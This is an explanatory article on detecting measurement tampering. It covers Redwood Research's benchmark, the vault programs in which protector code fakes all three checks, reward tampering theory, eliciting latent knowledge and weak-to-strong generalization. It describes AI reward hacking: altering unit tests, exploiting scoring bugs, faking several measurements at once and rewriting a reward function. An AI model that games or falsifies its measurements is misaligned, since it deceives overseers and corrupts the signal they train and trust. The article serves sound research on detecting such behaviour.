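# Detecting measurement tampering by checking whether multiple measurements reflect a real outcome

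## Two reasons why all the measurements can agree

Measurement tampering detection is a research problem in AI safety that concerns AI systems that learn from measured results. A developer wants some outcome but cannot observe it directly, so they reward the system whenever several checks indicate that the outcome occurred. All the checks can come out positive either because the system achieved the outcome or because it interfered with every check. A detector is a program meant to tell these two cases apart, even though the checks give the same results in both.

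*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces four datasets for studying the problem. Its everyday example is a model that writes code and earns reward when unit tests pass (a unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one). The model can write correct code, or it can alter the tests so that they pass regardless. Cheating of this general kind already happens. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task to get impossibly high scores. Measurement tampering is narrower, because the system has to falsify several measurements at once.

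### A diamond in a list

One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs about a vault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the original scenario, in which a hypothetical AI operates a vault's security system. In the programs, the vault is an object holding a list that initially contains one item, a Diamond.

In each program, a block of code labelled "protector" acts on the vault, then a block labelled "robber" does, and then three print statements check the vault. The first prints the greatest shine of anything in the list, the second prints the greatest hardness, and the third prints a text description of the vault. A diamond has a shine and hardness of 5, so the first two checks are positive if they print 5. The third is positive if the text contains the word "Diamond". The overseer wants a Diamond object to still be in the list after both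 blocks have run.

Here are three such programs. In all of them, the robber's code removes the last item in the list, and only the protector's code differs.

| | Real positive | Plain negative | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds shiny glass to the end of the list | Does nothing | Replaces the shine function, puts a hard rock at the front of the list, replaces the text description |
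| Item the robber removes | The glass | The diamond | The diamond |
| Left in the vault | The diamond | Nothing | The rock |
| Shine check | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Hardness check | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Name check | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Diamond in the vault? | Yes | No | No |

In the fake positive, the protector's code deals with each check separately. It replaces the function behind the shine check with one that always returns 5, and it replaces the vault's text description with a fixed string that mentions a diamond, so neither result depends on the vault's contents anymore. The hardness check still runs as written and prints the hardness of the hardest object in the list, but that object is now a rock as hard as a diamond. If the code had left out any one of these three tricks, the measurements would have disagreed, with two positive and one negative.

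Roger and colleagues write *x* for the input, which describes the situation and the actions taken. Here the input is the text of the program. The measurements are m1, m2, ..., mk, with k = 3 in the vault, and each is either positive (1) or negative (0). The outcome *y* is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not. An episode is one run from the starting situation to the final checks. If every measurement is 1, the episode is a real positive when *y* = 1 and a fake positive when *y* = 0. The terms "true positive" and "false positive" would mislead here because they describe whether a classifier's prediction was correct, while an episode is a real or fake positive whether or not anyone has tried to classify it.

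Anyone who knows a little Python can read these three programs and see where the diamond went. The problem becomes hard when nobody can follow the actions, so the data come in two parts. The trusted set contains episodes simple enough for the overseer to be sure that there was no tampering, so every measurement equals *y*. The untrusted set contains a wider and harder range of episodes, for which the overseer has the measurements but not *y*. When the outcome occurs, all the measurements are almost always positive, but they are also all positive in some fake episodes, where the outcome did not occur.

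A developer could end up with two such sets by first training an AI to imitate human demonstrations and then training it further for reward. People understand what the AI does in the first phase and can rule out tampering. After the second phase its actions may be too hard to decipher. The overseer cannot get round this by checking a sample of the untrusted episodes by hand, since these are exactly the episodes that people do not understand. So the trusted set has examples in which the diamond stayed and examples in which it went, but the developer has no episode anywhere with the label "successful tampering". (The researchers do know *y* for their own datasets. They hold it back from the detection methods and use it to score them.)

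### Why the reward is the same in both cases

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in some situation and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. The policy is the part that chooses the actions, formally a rule π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*. In the vault, a policy would be a model that writes the protector's code.

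*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward from the observed reward. The intended reward would encourage the task the designer has in mind. The observed reward is the number the system actually receives, and training uses only this number.

Suppose the developer gives a reward R of 1 when all the measurements are positive and 0 otherwise. Over many episodes, the average reward of a policy is then

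E[R] = P(all measurements positive) = P(real positive) + P(fake positive).

The two probabilities are added together, so a policy that turned some of its real positives into fake ones, or the reverse, would get the same reward as before. This is also true of rules other than all-or-nothing. The developer could weight the measurements differently or give some reward for two positives out of three, but any reward that depends only on m1 to mk is the same whenever the measurements are the same. Further checks may make tampering harder, but tampering that succeeds will still get the same reward as a real positive.

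Protecting the diamond and tampering earn the same reward in an episode where they succeed, so training favours whichever succeeds more often. If one policy protects the diamond in 70 episodes out of 100 and never tampers, while another always loses the diamond but fakes all three checks in 90 out of 100, their average rewards are 0.7 and 0.9, and training favours the second. Everitt and colleagues make the same point using the idea of an instrumental goal, a means of obtaining reward. A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event raises the observed reward. Tampering always meets the second condition, so whether it is an instrumental goal depends on whether the system is able to tamper. When they wrote, they judged that most systems lacked the ability for serious tampering, and they expected the problem to become more common as capabilities grew.

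The measurements are the same for real and fake positives, so the developer needs another number to tell them apart. That number has to come from the input *x* or, if people cannot understand *x*, from a model that has learned to process it.

### The predictor, the probe and the score

The model is a measurement predictor, a language model that reads *x* and estimates how likely each measurement is to be positive. The developer can train it on both trusted and untrusted episodes, because the measurements are available for both. For the fake positive above, a good predictor must predict a shine of 5 for a vault that contains only a rock. To do this, it must somehow account for the replaced function, and its internal computation may also contain the information that the diamond is gone.

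A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. In the usual, linear case it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b),

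where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* the constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the network's own weights stay fixed, training the probe means choosing only *w* and *b*. So small a classifier can do little computing of its own. If it separates two kinds of episode well, the network had already represented the difference in a simple form.

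Roger and colleagues grade a detector by its Real vs Fake AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake positive. If three real positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fake positives score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one real and one fake positive. The real positive has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

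A perfect detector gets an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score the fake episode above the real one. A detector that used only the measurements would give every real and fake positive the same score, so it would get exactly 0.5, with ties counted as half. Since the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't require choosing a threshold below which an episode counts as suspicious. Even at 0.9, the fake episode still scores higher in one pair out of ten.

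### What counts as measurement tampering

These behaviours have several overlapping names. The glossary in Roger and colleagues' paper uses reward hacking as the general term for cases where an AI does something bad but the training algorithm still receives a high reward. If the behaviour also earns a high reward under the developers' written definition, the glossary calls it specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies another student's homework to do well on an assignment. If the reward is low under the written definition and only the delivered reward is high, the glossary calls it reward tampering, which would be like the student altering the mark book.

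Measurement tampering occurs when an AI does something bad and purposefully interferes with several measurements at the same time, so that it appears to have done something good. The measurements must also be robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance. A hard rock might end up in a vault for innocent reasons, but not together with a shine function that always returns 5 and a forged description. This condition excludes many ordinary bad proxies. For example, if a company uses time spent on its website to measure user satisfaction, unhappy users may stay for a long time without anyone having interfered with the time measurement.

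The vault programs do not strictly meet this definition either. The researchers wrote the tricks themselves, and no AI with an incentive to tamper was involved, so they describe their datasets as toy versions of the phenomenon. The term also covers measurements that do not come from devices. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post the same team published in December 2023, lists threatening the people who rate an AI's work alongside disabling tests and replacing a camera feed.

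According to the glossary, measurement tampering can be either specification gaming or reward tampering, depending on how the developers wrote down the reward. If the written reward is "+1 if there appears to be a diamond in the vault", faking the checks is specification gaming. If it is "+1 if there is a diamond in the vault", the same action is reward tampering. This is awkward because the AI and the vault are the same in both cases. The paper's introduction simply calls measurement tampering a type of specification gaming.

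This overlap predates the paper. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They separate reward tampering from gaming in general, but they also describe this second type as a kind of gaming. Their test for tampering starts from the relationship that designers assume between what the reward function observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. Designers allow this relationship to vary within limits, for instance when a robot turns its head, and tampering means pushing it outside those limits.

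The rock in the vault shows how much the test depends on judgement. The hardness check correctly indicated that the vault contained something with a hardness of 5, so one could call the rock plain specification gaming. In a similar case, Everitt and colleagues count placing a picture in front of a camera as tampering. The camera still shows what is in front of it, but the image no longer tracks what matters for the task. By that reasoning, the rock is tampering too.

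Later papers use these terms differently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates reward hacking with specification gaming, but also lists specification gaming and reward tampering as two of six categories of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training and studies specification gaming in models already in use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, separates gaming from tampering. A 2024 experiment it covers gives a reason to treat them as different behaviours, because one led to the other. Language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in under one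 percent of cases, and the course of training was artificial.

In January 2025, Oliver Daniels, a researcher who had worked with the benchmark, reviewed *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the blog post that accompanied the paper. He found the distinctions between measurement tampering, specification gaming and reward tampering "too slippery". He argued that if measurement tampering can be a form of specification gaming, it is unclear how it differs from specification gaming in general, and in what sense the measurements are robust and redundant.

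The team's own posts partly explain how measurement tampering differs from specification gaming. The first thing to try against specification gaming is a better specification on paper, while the first thing to try against measurement tampering is more robust measurements in the world. Another difference, described in the December 2023 post, is that the measurements are supposed to be enough to understand the situation as long as nobody tampers with them, so innocent mistakes are not a concern. That gives "robust" a fairly clear meaning, though developers still have to judge for each task whether the measurements would be enough.

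The team had conceded the larger point in the same post, a year before Daniels wrote. They said they had not found a precise definition that would settle whether a given dataset has the right structure, and they named the fuzziness of the properties they rely on as the main weakness of the approach. This does not affect the scoring of the experiments, because "all measurements positive and *y* = 0" is exact. But it does make it harder to generalize from the datasets, because a developer with a new task and a new set of checks has no definition for deciding whether a detector that worked on the vault should be expected to work there.

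## What agreement among measurements proves on its own

The simplest check an overseer can run uses only the measurements, not the actions. It can indicate what share of all-positive episodes is probably real, but it cannot rank one above another. That share depends much more on how the measurements go wrong than on the number of measurements.

### A worked example

Suppose the outcome occurs in half of all episodes, and all three sensors are positive whenever it does. When the outcome does not occur, each sensor has a 10% chance of a false positive, independently of the others. All three are then wrong together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Out of 100,000 episodes, 50,000 are real positives and 50 are fake, so fakes make up about 0.1% of the all-positive episodes.

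If something fakes all three sensors at once in 2% of the failures, and the sensors err independently as before in the other 98%, then the 50,000 failures include 1,000 where all three readings are faked and 49 where all three are positive by chance. About 2.1% of the all-positive episodes are therefore actually failures.

Let *e* be each sensor's error rate, *c* the share of failures with joint faking and *k* the number of sensors. The probability that all sensors are positive in a failed episode is

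P(all positive | y = 0) = c + (1 − c)eᵏ.

If we call this number *f*, Bayes' rule gives f / (1 + f) as the share of fakes among all-positive episodes, because the outcome occurs half the time.

| Sensors | No joint faking | Joint faking in 2% of failures | Joint faking in half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10.6% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 33.4% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 2.0% | 33.3% |

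Going from three sensors to ten eliminates nearly all the accidents but none of the 1,000 joint fakes. A full set of positives multiplies the odds that the outcome occurred by 1/f, which can never exceed 1/c. With joint faking in 2% of failures, no number of sensors can multiply the odds by more than 50, whereas three sensors with purely independent errors multiply them by 1,000.

The last column shows what could happen if training rewards all-positive episodes and the policy gets better at faking. The outcome still occurs half the time, but the share of all-positive episodes rises from 51% to 75%, and the average reward rises with it. The sensors also disagree less often, in under 7% of episodes instead of about 13%. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of reliable sensors would become more confident, even though a third of the positives would now be fake.

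The overseer can estimate the independent error rate from disagreements among the measurements, but cannot estimate the amount of joint faking from the measurements. Episodes with one positive are nine times as common as episodes with two, as an error rate of 10% would produce. But any given pattern of measurements would have the same frequency in all three of these cases: the outcome occurs in 50% of episodes and joint faking in 2% of the failures, the outcome occurs in 51% of episodes and nobody fakes anything, or the outcome never occurs and joint faking accounts for 51% of all episodes. More data of the same kind would not help the overseer choose between them.

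### Errors with a common cause

Using several measurements protects against errors that have separate causes, such as a dirty lens on one camera and a flat battery in another sensor. It protects much less against a cause that affects every measurement. In the vault programs, some tampering actions replace the whole vault with a fake one that has similar properties to a vault with a diamond in it, so a single action can turn several checks positive.

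The common cause can also be the policy itself. In the fake positive described earlier, the same piece of protector code produced all three tricks. If the reward requires all the checks to be positive, training does not reinforce a policy that fakes only two. It favours policies whose tricks succeed together, so the errors become dependent even if the sensors share no parts.

Several established methods for combining observations assume that this problem does not arise. Roger and colleagues discuss multi-view learning, which infers a hidden state from several observations and often assumes that the observations are statistically independent given that state. Their datasets violate this assumption because the outcome (whether there is a diamond) is only a small part of the situation that produces the measurements.

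The checks' errors are far from independent in the vault data. Of the untrusted training episodes, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% are negative on every check and 15% are inconsistent. A fifth of the all-positive episodes are therefore fake. If the diamond is missing from all the inconsistent episodes, each check is wrongly positive in about 29% of failures. Independent errors at that rate would make all three checks wrong in 2.5% of failures, but in the data this happens in about 17%. The researchers chose these proportions, so the data don't show how common tampering would be in practice.

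### When a majority is enough

Some guarantees exist for combining unreliable sources, but they require a limit on how many sources can be corrupt. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show what happens without such a limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between states. Each state has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards from the start.

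If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, so it acts identically in both, and a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. The paper's example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. From the observed rewards alone, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

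Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve this by itself. The paper constructs a class of simple environments with at most two corrupt states, in which both an ordinary reward-maximizing agent and an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still have almost the largest possible regret. In these environments, the agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check a corrupt one against.

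The positive result applies when an agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a person's evaluation. Suppose that at most *q* states give corrupt information. The agent can then learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With more than 2*q* observations, the correct ones outnumber the corrupt ones, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

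If at most *q* measurements can be false and more than *q* of them agree, at least one of those is correct, so they all are. Three positive sensors would prove that the diamond is in the vault if the overseer knew that the policy could fake at most two. In measurement tampering, the policy can fake all three, so their agreement proves nothing. Everitt and colleagues state more generally that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

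The safe state is another solution, since one observation that nobody can corrupt is enough. The trusted set does not provide such an observation, because it consists of other episodes and the theorem would require a safe view of the untrusted episode itself.

Control engineers have found a similar limit for physical systems under attack. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study a system whose state x changes over time according to known linear equations:

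x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

Here y(t) is the list of readings from *p* sensors, and e(t) is what the attacker adds to them. The attacker can add any numbers to the readings of a fixed set of at most *q* sensors, and the defender does not know which sensors these are. The defender can always recover the state exactly if and only if any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors over the period observed.

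Suppose two states differ in their readings on only 2q sensors. If the system is in the first state, an attacker can change *q* of those readings to match the second. If it is in the second state, an attacker can change the other *q* to match the first. The defender receives the same data either way, so nobody can guarantee recovering the state once half of the sensors are under attack. For almost all choices of the matrices A and C, recovery is possible when fewer than half of the sensors are under attack.

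The ideal method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings. This search is too slow in general, so Fawzi and colleagues tested a faster approximation on a simulated power network with 35 sensors, using 200 runs for each number of attacked sensors. The approximation recovered the network's state in every run with up to four attacked sensors and in over 90% of runs with up to twelve. They chose the attacked sensors at random, which makes an attack easier to withstand than if the sensors were chosen deliberately.

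The simulation also protected one sensor, which measured the angle of a generator's rotor, because the other 34 cannot determine the state without it. By the paper's criterion, this network therefore has no guarantee against an attack on even one sensor if the attacker can choose any sensor. The guarantee depends on how many sensors respond to the difference between two states, which can be too few even in a network with many sensors.

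The search for the smallest explanation would accept every fake positive in the vault example, because a diamond in the vault with no attacked sensors fully explains three positive checks.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The results so far treat each source as either corrupt or reliable. Sources often share only some of their errors, as when AI models score the work of other models. Developers sometimes average the scores of several such judges so that a response cannot get a high score by exploiting one judge's mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses which errors this averaging removes and which ones a search for high scores can still exploit.

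Suppose there are *J* judges whose errors all have the variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean score then has the variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the judges' average error falls towards zero as the number of judges grows. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance never falls below σ²/2, so any number of judges is equivalent to at most two independent ones. Ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8. This limit is the continuous counterpart of the limit on the ten sensors.

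Disagreement among the judges reflects only the part of the error that they do not share. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal the shared part. Adding any quantity that varies between responses to their true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves all the scores unchanged, and therefore the disagreement too. To find the shared error, a developer needs either an outside check of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

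They then consider a system that generates *K* responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Such a search favours good responses, but it also favours responses that the judges overrate. If very large errors are sufficiently rare (the technical condition is that the errors are sub-Gaussian), the selected response's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

b + √(2v log K),

where *b* is the judges' average bias on that prompt and *v* bounds the spread of their mean error. The loss in quality compared with the best of the *K* responses is on average at most 2√(2v log K). Both bounds grow slowly with the search. Going from 2 candidates to 32 makes the square-root term about 2.2 times as large.

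The result also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given everything the search has already found. The paper acknowledges that this condition can fail when a policy is trained during the search. This is a serious gap for measurement tampering, because a policy that has learned a way to tamper can use it in every episode instead of finding it once in *K* attempts.

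The experiments support the theory but also show that an ensemble may add little. In simulations with normally distributed errors, none of the 120 combinations of settings exceeded the bounds, as expected when the assumptions hold by construction. Four real judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Going from one judge to these four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one text generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Each comparison used a single panel of each size, so part of the difference may reflect which judges were on the panels.

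A better-controlled test used five judges and GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers a program can check. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37%. Using five judges instead of one improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The researchers also tried other ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, which is the closest equivalent to requiring every measurement to be positive. None of these methods selected clearly better answers than the mean.

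They also derived a certificate that uses outside checks of quality to put a limit on the possible error. With only 80 pairs of answers from the real mathematics data, the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

A developer cannot work out the risk of joint failure from the correlations between pairs of sensors alone. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Josef Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, suppose two sensors err according to separate coin flips, each erring on heads, and a third errs whenever the two coins match. Every pair of sensors is uncorrelated, but all three err together a quarter of the time. If the third errs whenever the coins differ instead, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the three never all err together.

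### Wrong readings and real changes

An overseer could measure the consequences of an outcome instead of measuring the outcome again. If a thermometer shows that an oven is hot but the bread inside stays raw, the reading is probably wrong. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical method. Every variable in its model has a true value and a recorded value. In a measurement anomaly, only the recorded value is wrong, so the variable's effects stay normal. In a mechanistic anomaly, the true value itself has an unusual cause, and the change spreads to its effects.

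The method was applied to 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a trip that took 0.2 minutes and cost $2.50. The pick-up and drop-off points were almost the same, so the method classified the distance as a measurement error. Another trip covered 1.8 miles and cost $52, and the total charge was consistent with that fare. The method correctly classified this as a change of mechanism, because trips to and from JFK airport have a flat fare of $52.

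For a broad class of models with normally distributed noise, Suhr and colleagues prove that the data almost always determine how often each kind of anomaly occurs. The proof assumes that the causal graph (which variables affect which) and the system's normal behaviour are known, and that anomalies are rare and occur independently of one another. The one exception is a variable that affects no other variable in the model. A wrong reading of that variable looks exactly like a real change in it, however much data is available.

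In tests on Causal Chambers, a physical test rig with known causal structure, the method placed 90% of the true causes among its top candidates when the anomalies were of medium strength and it had the correct graph. On a biological dataset with weaker anomalies, it and all its competitors did poorly. The researchers simulated measurement errors by replacing individual readings, so these tests do not show how well the method would work against a policy that falsifies all the readings together. The assumption of independence would make such a policy harder to detect, because it implies that several simultaneous faults are improbable.

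The vault also illustrates the exception. The shine and hardness of its contents affect nothing later in the program except the checks. In the fake positive, the shine reading is wrong and the hardness reading reflects a real change, yet both checks print 5. The overseer could add a later step that depends on the true contents, but would need another measurement to observe the result, and the policy might learn to fake that measurement too.

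## Eliciting latent knowledge: what the predicting model may know

An overseer who cannot trust the measurements can look inside the model that predicts them, which may contain information the measurements don't provide. Christiano and colleagues used the name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the problem of getting a model to report such information when nobody can check its answers. Measurement tampering detection is a special case of this problem.

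### A predictor and a reporter

In this version of the vault story, the building has a camera and many machines that can stop a robber, but the owner does not know how to operate them. The owner therefore trains a predictor. It receives the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and it outputs the footage the camera would record if the vault took those actions. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program looks for the actions whose predicted footage gets the highest rating.

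If a plan involves taping a picture of the diamond over the camera lens, the predicted footage gets as good a rating as footage of the real diamond. To predict that footage, though, the predictor must somehow take the picture into account. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output on the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter shares the computation that the predictor uses to infer what is happening. If the reporter is accurate, the owner can reject any plan that loses the diamond, even without understanding the trick.

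They have no formal definition of what the predictor "knows". Roughly, they look for a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and improves its predictions. Some fake positives may not meet this condition. In the vault program with the rock, a model can only predict a hardness of 5 by keeping track of what is in the list. But if the protector's code had replaced all three checks with fixed outputs, a model could predict the results by representing the tampering, without necessarily representing where the diamond went. Roger and colleagues have a similar doubt about another of their datasets, in which a model may be able to predict whether a piece of code will pass certain tests without determining whether the code is correct.

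### Two reporters with the same answers

The owner cannot label the difficult episodes, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones. In these, a weak AI operates the vault, and people can see everything that happens and write down the right answers. The owner hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows that show which variables depend on which. People also have a Bayes net in their heads, with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one for where the diamond is. Two quite different reporters could then come out of the training:

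- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It finds the point in space that contains the diamond and outputs whether that point is inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** uses only the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and outputs that.

Here is how they would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

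| Episode | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond goes and the camera shows it | No | No |
| The diamond goes and the tampering is obvious | No | No |
| The diamond goes and no person could notice the tampering | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only on the last kind of episode, and the training data cannot include correct labels for it because people would label it incorrectly. On the other three kinds, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). Adding a million more easy examples would change both losses by the same amount.

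Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 episodes and get 20 of them wrong in ways that the simulator reproduces. The simulator then matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator misses 20. Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to reduce such errors, such as training another AI to point out where a person might be mistaken. They focus mostly on the case with perfect labels, because even then both reporters fit the data equally well. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data. They find it plausible that this bias would favour the direct translator, but they have no argument that it must.

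### Harder examples and extra penalties

One way to break the tie is to get correct labels for episodes that would fool an observer. A person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the episodes truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, gets it right. This second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

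AI assistants could extend this limit by teaching the operator more physics. But finding useful patterns by training a network directly may be much easier than discovering them in a form people can follow. The predictor could therefore still use knowledge that the operator and the assistants lack.

Another approach keeps the easy data and adds a penalty meant to discourage the human simulator. One option is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator's complexity depends only on that human model, while the translator may get more complex as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "how many people are in the room" could need a long translation. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the simulator.

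The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a different kind of penalty, one that favours reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is safe or the tampering is perfect, so its answers vary less than the translator's. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage, which would make its answers more variable but no more accurate.

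The overseer could also compare the reporter's answers across episodes. If two episodes are almost identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, that is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues argue, however, that a reporter might learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, though they say this argument is far from conclusive.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deliberately sets a strict standard. It rejects a strategy if it can describe one plausible predictor for which the strategy would fail, because the goal is a strategy that still works for systems much more capable than people. Such a rejection is little evidence of how often the strategy would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for this strict version at perhaps 50%.

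### What tampering detection adds

In measurement tampering detection, the measurement predictor takes the place of the camera predictor. The detector is a reporter that only has to answer whether the outcome occurred. The trusted set supplies the easy examples.

The counterpart of the human simulator is a classifier that reports whether all the measurements are positive. Its labels match the outcome exactly on the trusted set, but on the untrusted set they differ from it, mainly on the fake positives, the episodes that matter. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would therefore be useless as a detector, with a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.5. Roger and colleagues point out that the activations must contain the information this classifier needs, because the model was trained to predict whether all the measurements would be positive. Whether the activations also represent the outcome in a simple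 form is an open question for each model and task.

So far this is the same problem with different names, but the overseer has more information. The question is about a concrete, short-term outcome, so the measurements arrive soon enough to use in training. There are several measurements, or at least one with many parts, such as a video. The untrusted set also provides measurements for difficult episodes, including episodes where the measurements disagree, whereas the simplest ELK strategy trains the reporter only on easy episodes.

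Christiano and colleagues also considered adding sensors, but were not satisfied because sophisticated plans might defeat them all. They thought that having to keep installing more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI was an unstable situation. Tampering detection instead uses the extra measurements to learn what tampering looks like.

This approach relies on two hopes. The first is that failed attempts at tampering may leave measurements that contradict each other, while honest failures would usually leave them all negative. The second is that the measurements may agree for a different reason in fake positives than in real positives and trusted episodes. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to find this difference inside the predictor.

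The benchmark paper argues that these features make tampering detection easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, but calls this view speculative. A single yes-or-no measurement would not be enough, because it cannot be inconsistent with itself and there is no other measurement to compare it with. The structure must also appear inside the predictor, because we cannot inspect the workings of the outside world the way we can inspect a model's.

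A simpler idea is to ask a chat model whether the diamond is there. The authors expect this to work on at least some of their datasets, but they worry about cases in which the model understands more than people do. Text written by people contains no examples of answers that required superhuman understanding, so the model may well give the answer that people would give. In the discussion below *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a defender of the research accepted that simply asking might work even for quite powerful models. The defender suggested that it might fail for a future protein-design model trained by reward, whose proteins could work for reasons that people do not understand.

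### Learning from a weaker supervisor

That post compares tampering detection with the broader problem of training a model more capable than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024, first released in 2023). They used a small language model to stand in for the people who will one day supervise AI systems that outperform them.

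They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their main result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Here *supervisor* is the small model's accuracy, *student* is the large model's accuracy when trained on the small model's labels, and *ceiling* is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 72% and 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. If the large model only reproduced the small model's labels, the PGR would be 0.

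The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest student with the smallest supervisor had a median PGR of about 25%. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised the median to nearly 80%. PGR was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and usually about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

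In tampering detection, the weak supervisor is an overseer who has only the measurements. A small model mislabels examples that are too hard for it, while a fake positive is mislabeled because something interfered with the measurements. That interference gives the overseer's mistakes a structure that a detector might be able to use, but it also makes them systematic, since every fake positive is wrong in the direction that earns reward.

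The confidence term relies on the student representing the truth more prominently than the supervisor's mistakes. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that the opposite is very likely for models trained on human text or trained to predict measurements that are often false. When tampering is common, a measurement predictor is in the second group, because its training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence term could then make the model more confident about the measurements rather than the truth.

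### Searching for consistent beliefs

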